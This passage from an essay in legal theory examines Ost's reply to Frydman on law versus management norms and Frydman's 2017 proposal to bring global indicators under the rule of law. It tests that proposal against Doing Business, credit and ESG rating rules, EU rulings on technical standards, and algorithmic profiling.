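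In the first model, one system rules alone. Ost places Frydman's sentence about steering under this heading, just after Auguste Comte's hope that engineers would replace jurists and Pierre-Joseph Proudhon's prophecy that the workshop would make government disappear. Ost rejects the model because defeated systems survive and resist. His example is the American judge Jed Rakoff, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission asked to approve a settlement in which Citigroup would pay without admitting or denying anything. Rakoff wanted to know the facts, noted that shareholders would be paying for a wrong they had not committed, and refused. An appeal court overruled him. For Ost, economic logic won, but a judge had made the claims of justice heard. The case is less clear than Ost suggests, because the appeal judges were also applying law and disagreed with Rakoff about how far a court should defer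 to a public agency.

The second model keeps the systems apart. The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* that each social good has its own principle of distribution, so money, for instance, should not buy political power. Ost sympathises but thinks such a society would be unmanageable. When the spheres conflict, as they do whenever a parliament divides money between courts and hospitals, somebody has to decide between them, and Walzer conceded that their principles do not harmonise.

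Ost therefore prefers a third model, in which one system dominates and the others adapt to it. He calls this adaptation "collaboration" and intends the word's connotation of compromise with an occupier. He thinks the market now dominates, and that technical and management norms flourish because they suit it.

Ost uses two terms to describe what happens to law under this dominance. The first, "entanglement", means that law and management each limit, use and rework the other. Bergé (2018), in *La normativité au pluriel*, gives a good example, though he does not use Ost's term. A phone that follows a mobile network standard must use inventions that other companies have patented. Standards bodies therefore ask the patent holders to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but leave the price open. A judge who has to fix the royalty needs patent law, contract law and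 the standard together. Bergé argues that norm-making is always incomplete in this way, and that jurists should work out methods for combining norms instead of seeing only competition between them.

Ost takes the metaphor of "catalysis" from the Quebec jurist Jean-Guy Belley. A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without appearing in the product, and law may likewise help another norm take effect while remaining out of sight. For example, a supplier who follows ISO 9001 may think only of the customer, but the customer's demand has force because a court would enforce the contract. On this view, counting only visible legal rules misses some of law's influence. The idea's weakness is that it is hard to refute, since a defender of law can treat law's apparent absence as a sign of its hidden influence.

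Ost's most useful suggestion is an analogy from linguistics. A language can safely borrow many foreign words, but a change in its syntax threatens its survival. He thinks law also has a syntax: public proceedings, argument from both sides, reasons based on texts, and the possibility of appeal. By this test, the EU's deficit limit is like a borrowed word. A judge's output target is more serious if it affects promotion and the judge can neither see the reasons for it nor contest it.

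Ost describes law as a second-level institution, by which he means that it comes second in time and in logic, not that it ranks above the economy or religion. Merchants, for example, had customs about debts before any court enforced them. Law takes up such existing norms and adds a third party who is neither creditor nor debtor, limits on the use of force, and a procedure for contesting the outcome. None of law's purposes is unique to it. Ost compares them to the scales, sword and blindfold of Justice. Each also belongs to some other figure, but only Justice has all three.

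### How far Ost and Frydman disagree

Ost's reply contradicts Frydman less than his first model suggests. Frydman wrote "as if", and Chérot reports that Frydman's programme aims less to prophesy the death or decline of law than to study every form of regulation that works. Ost himself warns that the empire of law could shrink to an archipelago, and that the rising tide of other norms might submerge even that. He also says openly that his account of law as a second-level institution describes what law can do if a society chooses to use it for freedom, equality and solidarity, so it does not refute Frydman's claim about what management norms are doing.

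Frydman and Ost disagree about whether law has features that set it apart, a question Frydman leaves open. Chérot describes Frydman's reservations about the German sociologist of law Gunther Teubner, who sees law's remaining role as managing conflicts between the norms of separate sectors. Frydman thinks this view gives law too small a role and ties it too closely to a separate legal order. Ost gives law a larger role than Teubner does, but the objection about a separate legal order applies to him as well.

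Ost has the stronger argument on this point. Without some account of what is distinctive about law, it is hard to say what people lose when a target replaces a rule. Frydman's own complaint about court management depended on such an account.

Rule-of-law scores are harder to fit into Ost's account. If law is a second level that reworks economic norms, then those who grade legal systems have added a level above it that takes law as its material. Ost describes their work as another case of entanglement. By his own criteria, law would regain its position only if those affected by a score could contest it before a third party.

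Frydman, meanwhile, had become interested in what people can gain from competition between norms. *La concurrence des normes globales* (Frydman 2018) examines three tools that could make the market economy more just: forum shopping, corporate social responsibility and technical standards. Forum shopping means choosing the court most likely to favour one's claim. Companies do this, but so can villagers who sue a multinational in its home country because their own courts will not hear them. Critics may also be able to use a company's code of conduct against it if a court is willing to treat the code as a promise. An injured worker can cite a safety standard as evidence of what a careful employer would have done. Here the weaker party uses the same tactic that Microsoft used when it moved between ECMA and ISO.

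These levers depend on a court, which supports Ost's view that law still has a role of its own. They can also fail in court, as in the Total affair, on which Frydman published an article in 2007. Burmese refugees accused the French oil company in the Belgian courts of complicity in forced labour on a pipeline in Burma, but the proceedings ended in 2008 without a trial.

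## The 2017 proposal to put indicators under the rule of law, and its tests since

Forum shopping and similar tactics help the weaker party only if a court will hear the case, and courts rarely hear complaints against a ranking. Frydman addresses this gap in *From accuracy to accountability*, from a law journal's December 2017 issue. He proposes that people who govern through indicators should have to obey the rule of law, and that judges should be able to enforce that obligation.

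### The argument and the formalist objection

Under the proposal, a device that is meant to govern people, or that does so in practice, should meet the conditions that legal rules must meet, adjusted for its different form. Frydman counts some global indicators as such devices. He concludes that they must be accurate to be legitimate, but that accuracy is not enough, because the people behind them must also answer for the power they exercise.

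Suppose a development bank scores countries on how easily employers can dismiss staff, and lends more cheaply to those with high scores. Even if every figure is correct, a worker who loses protection because parliament wanted the cheaper loan can still ask who chose that measure and where to challenge it. If a ministry had removed the protection by decree, the worker could have gone to court. Frydman sees no reason why the worker should have less protection against the indicator than against the decree, and thinks unofficial forms of power call for particular vigilance.

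Frydman expects an objection from lawyers who define law by its form. For the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule belongs to a legal system if it meets criteria that the system's officials share, such as enactment by parliament. For Kelsen, a norm is valid if a higher norm authorised someone to make it. Indicators pass neither test, so on this view the conditions for valid law do not apply to them. Frydman replies that many legal theorists reject this narrow view. Perelman called official rules "norms in uniforms" and observed that norms out of uniform affect the law too.

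This reply does not fully answer the objection. A follower of Hart could agree that some indicators are dangerous and that parliament should regulate them, but still deny that judges may review them before parliament has acted. Frydman seems to want judges to have that power already, since he says his principles determine the legality of indicators as well as their legitimacy.

His second premise has also met resistance. Frydman and Van Waeyenberge invited the legal scholar David Nelken to speak at a colloquium in Brussels in 2016, which led to a companion article, *The Legitimacy of Global Social Indicators* (Nelken 2018). In it, Nelken points out that we do not test every social influence on behaviour for legitimacy, and wonders whether indicators are just "global gossip". American rating agencies have successfully defended their mistaken ratings in a similar way, by calling them mere opinions.

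Frydman proposes to test effects case by case. A critic must show that the indicator belongs to a specific device that affects, or aims to affect, the law or people's rights. This would exclude most gossip. But the compiler of an indicator may not control its effects. Nelken makes this point about parents who choose universities by their rank. Similarly, it would be odd to hold a statistician responsible because a foreign donor started to allocate aid by the statistician's poverty estimates. It would be better to challenge the donor's decision, and Frydman's wording allows for this, since he wants the whole management system to be accountable as well as the figure.

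### Four principles

Frydman borrows much of his remedy from global administrative law, a school led by Sabino Cassese in Italy and by Benedict Kingsbury and Richard Stewart at New York University. Its members apply the duties of domestic administrators, such as impartiality and fair procedure, to international bodies, including private ones. Frydman derives four principles for indicators.

The principle of publicity requires compilers to publish their choice of variables, how they collect data and how they combine the results. Frydman allows no exceptions, and he considers any use of an indicator for government highly suspicious if its compiler refuses because of intellectual property or business secrecy. A reader of a rule-of-law score could then find out that property counts twice as much as fair trials.

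*Competence, independence and integrity.* Qualified people must do the work honestly and by scientific methods. The organisation must also disclose who runs it, who pays for it and how it prevents conflicts of interest.

*Justification and rectification.* Those whom an indicator assesses must be able to access, complete and correct the data about them. Experts and others affected must also be able to discuss the method.

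*Liability and judicial review.* Compilers who commit fraud, gross negligence or serious breaches of method or professional ethics should be liable to those harmed by a false assessment, and to members of the public who relied on it. Fraud should also be a crime. Judges should be able to check whether the norms built into the indicator violate human rights or other international law.

The last principle could threaten press freedom, since newspapers publish rankings too. Frydman therefore rules out censorship and any official monopoly on publishing indicators. He also wants to protect compilers from pressure that might deter them from publishing. The controls apply after publication, and they cover the use of an indicator as well as its production. For example, a newspaper could publish a league table of hospitals without permission. If a ministry then closed the lowest-ranked hospital, a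 judge could annul the closure without taking any action against the newspaper. Frydman does not spell out this distinction between publishing a ranking and acting on it, but it seems the best way to reconcile press freedom with legal control of indicators.

### Doing Business

His main example is Doing Business, the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. The Bank offered governments a "reform simulator", which estimated how a change in the law would affect their rank, and a library of hundreds of reform texts to use as models. By the Bank's count, governments had carried out more than 2,400 business-friendly reforms since 2004. More than fifty states had set up committees to improve their rank.

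Frydman considers this conclusive. The simulator and the library do settle the question of intention, since nobody builds such tools just to describe the world. The count of reforms is weaker evidence that the ranking had an effect, because the Bank was measuring the success of its own product and governments amend company and tax law for many reasons. The 2015 edition covered 189 economies, so 2,400 reforms over about ten years is little more than one per economy per year. To show that the ranking caused them, we would need to know what governments would have done without it, perhaps by comparing the areas of law the Bank scored with similar areas it did not. The committees are better evidence because their stated purpose was to improve a rank, though they may have achieved nothing.

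According to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group had a draft of this final report ready on 8 September 2021. Eight days later the Bank's management ended Doing Business, and the evaluators replaced their recommendations with general lessons for people who use other indicators.

The collapse began in June 2020, when the World Bank says it received internal reports of irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. It paused the next edition and ordered audits. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the board. Lawder reported for Reuters that the investigators found senior leaders of the Bank had pressed staff to alter data to improve China's position. The published 2018 edition ranked China 78th; without the changes, it would have ranked 85th. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed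 the findings.

Judged by Frydman's principles, the Bank's record was mixed. It published its method, but the method would not have shown readers that someone had changed the data. The Bank failed most clearly on independence. That failure was likely to happen because the Bank lent money to the governments it ranked and advised them on reform. Rectification is harder to judge, because a government that can ask for a correction can also ask for a favour. The right to correct data therefore needs a public record of who asked for what. Judicial review played no part. International organisations are largely immune from suit in national courts, and the investigators reported to the Bank's own board.

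Critics had also attacked the norms built into the ranking. Nelken cites a successful campaign in South Africa against a World Bank indicator that treated weak protection for workers as good for business, but he calls the case exceptional because the indicator conflicted with other international agreements. The Bretton Woods Project's *Global civil society achieves significant victory* (2021) presents the end of Doing Business as a win for these critics. But the World Bank's closing statement (2021) stressed trust in its research and the irregularities in the data. The Bank ended Doing Business because of inaccurate data, which even those who defend indicators as pure description would condemn.

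Its successor, Business Ready (B-READY), appeared in October 2024 with 50 economies, and the 2025 edition covered 101. It scores regulation, public services and how efficiently firms can operate in practice separately, with no single overall ranking. The World Bank's *General Methodology* provides for data safeguards, approval procedures, public access to detailed data and results that others can replicate. The scores also measure absolute differences, so a country that stays at 60 points doesn't drop when others improve, as it would in a ranking.

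These rules address publicity and integrity fairly directly, but the Bank both writes and applies them, so they do not provide the outside review that Frydman wants. The new format has also not ended comparison between countries. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, describes a 2026 meeting at which senior officials, business leaders and Bank staff discussed how to remove the "bottlenecks" behind Ghana's scores. Ghana had 72 points for financial services but only 34 for market competition, which put it in the bottom fifth of economies. The meeting is an early sign that B-READY may steer governments as Doing Business was meant to, though it is not itself a change in the law.

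### Credit and ESG ratings

Private rating agencies have come under much tighter legal control than the World Bank. They had given high ratings to securities based on American mortgages, which then collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. American and European legislators responded with reforms that Frydman matches to his principles. Agencies had to publish the basis of their ratings, separate rating from paid consulting, and let those they rated see the grounds and correct mistakes. Investors and public authorities also sued them, sometimes successfully. In 2012, an Australian judge held Standard & Poor's liable to town councils that had bought notes with its top rating and lost most of their money. Since 2013, EU law has allowed investors and issuers to claim damages from an agency that breaks some of its rules intentionally or through gross negligence.

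Frydman adds that such reforms "paradoxically" strengthen the agencies, because meeting legal requirements makes an agency look more trustworthy. The law also supports the agencies through rules that allow some institutions to buy only bonds rated "investment grade". Nelken quotes Kevin Davis, Kingsbury and Sally Engle Merry, who argue that such rules make major changes to the system more costly. Elsewhere Nelken notes that the agencies survived the 2008 crash although many people blamed them for it, so an indicator can outlast widespread doubt about its legitimacy. Bringing indicators under law can therefore give them more power, though Frydman does not treat this as a reason to leave agencies unregulated.

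The EU has since applied the same approach to ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as emissions and the independence of the board. In November 2024 it adopted a regulation that applies from 2 July 2026. Providers need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority. They must publish information about their methods, keep consulting separate from rating, and give companies a chance to point out factual errors before a first rating comes out.

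This closely follows Frydman's procedural principles, whether or not his article influenced it. But the EU's rules for both credit and ESG ratings forbid public authorities to interfere with the content or method of a rating. A regulator can punish a provider for hiding the weight it gives to labour rights, but cannot order it to increase that weight. The ban protects providers from political pressure, as Frydman wishes, but does not meet his demand that someone outside check the norms themselves.

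### Technical standards before the EU court

Frydman's best example of judges acting without new legislation is *James Elliott* (C-613/14), a case about a technical standard. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had laid crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked. In the builder's dispute with the supplier, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the EU about the harmonised standard for such stone. Private experts at CEN had written the standard, and nobody was obliged to follow it. On 27 October 2016, the Court of Justice nevertheless held for the first time that it had jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard.

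Frydman regards this as the "pragmatic path" and argues that the court should extend the same logic to EU policies based on indicators. The judgment gives him less support than he suggests. As well as relying on the standard's practical effects, the judges stressed that the Commission had requested the standard under a directive, supervised the work and published the reference in the EU's *Official Journal*. A follower of Kelsen could accept all of this, because a higher norm authorised each step. A university ranking has no such link to legislation. The power to interpret a standard also does not include the power to annul it.

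Two later judgments concern the publicity principle. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), a Dutch anti-smoking foundation challenged the ISO methods by which EU law measures tar and nicotine. Filters have tiny holes that let in air during the machine test, but smokers cover some of them with their fingers and lips, so the machine records less than people inhale. The court upheld the law but held that the ISO methods could not bind the general public, because the *Official Journal* had not published them. They could still bind manufacturers with access to the text. This case comes closest to Frydman's concerns, since a private standard determined an official measurement.

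In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect copyright. The court annulled the refusal because these standards form part of EU law and people have an overriding interest in knowing what the law requires of them. In 2017, Frydman had already rejected intellectual property as an excuse for secrecy. But the court's reasoning again depends on the link to EU law, so it does not help anyone who wants to see the formula behind a private ranking.

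### Professional discipline as an alternative

Statisticians might prefer to rely on their own professional standards. Fayolle, writing from inside the French statistical office, INSEE, argues for this in *« La gouvernance par les nombres » est-elle la fin de l’histoire*. He is responding to the French jurist Alain Supiot, who argues in *La Gouvernance par les nombres* (2015) that government by numbers is enslaving law. Supiot complains that statisticians classify people "in the shadows", without the open argument that a court requires before it classifies a case.

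Fayolle replies that statisticians increasingly debate their definitions with outsiders, notably in France's National Council for Statistical Information, and that good practice already discourages the abuse of averages. A competent statistician reports how widely a population varies as well as its average, and knows that the median may be quite different from the average. A figure also does not set a norm by itself. A count may show that Catholicism is the largest religion in France, but this gives Catholics no authority over the country's secular laws.

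His argument is good for national statistical offices, whose independence the law protects, but weaker for an organisation whose leaders can overrule the staff. Doing Business had trained compilers and a published method, yet the manipulation came to light only after two editions had appeared. Internal reports eventually exposed it, so professional conscience had some effect.

Fayolle himself does not think self-discipline is enough. He recalls that Soviet planners subordinated statistics to political bargaining as thoroughly as they did law, and concludes that statisticians need the rule of law to keep the public's trust. He also agrees with Supiot that any number with normative force must be open to argument from both sides, which brings him close to Frydman's principle of justification and rectification.

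More fundamentally, Nelken thinks it would be "quixotic" to judge indicators by conventional standards of legitimacy if their spread is changing what people accept as authority and accountability. He also warns against idealising law, which likewise simplifies facts, imposes categories and invites gaming. And contesting an indicator can strengthen it, because a government that disputes its rank implicitly accepts the ranking. The warning about law is fair, since Frydman's picture of a struggle between the rule of law and indicators risks idealising law. But "quixotic" is too strong for commercial raters in Europe, where legislators have imposed ordinary legal duties on them. It fits the World Bank better, since no outside court or regulator has comparable power over its indicators.

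### Frydman on algorithms

Frydman has since extended his concern with control to artificial intelligence. In 2024 he co-edited *L'intelligence artificielle face à l'État de droit* with Charly Derave and Nathan Genicot. One of its chapters, *Le spectre du crédit social* (2024), takes its title from schemes that score citizens' conduct. In the abstract of a lecture at the Collège de France, Frydman traces profiling to the nineteenth-century tradition of Quetelet, which used probabilities as norms. He writes that authorities often deploy these techniques too early and without adequate control, which threatens people's rights and their ability to learn the reasons for decisions. He mentions several "industrial-scale disasters" but does not identify them. He expects this kind of regulation to last and wants safeguards that also rely on technology, whereas in 2017 he relied on publication, correction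 and the courts.

Nelken's comparison of indicators with algorithms suggests why the earlier safeguards might not be enough. A ranking has to be public to shame anyone, so those ranked can at least see and dispute it. An algorithm, by contrast, can steer people who do not know what standard it applies to them, and its owner may claim property rights to keep that standard secret.
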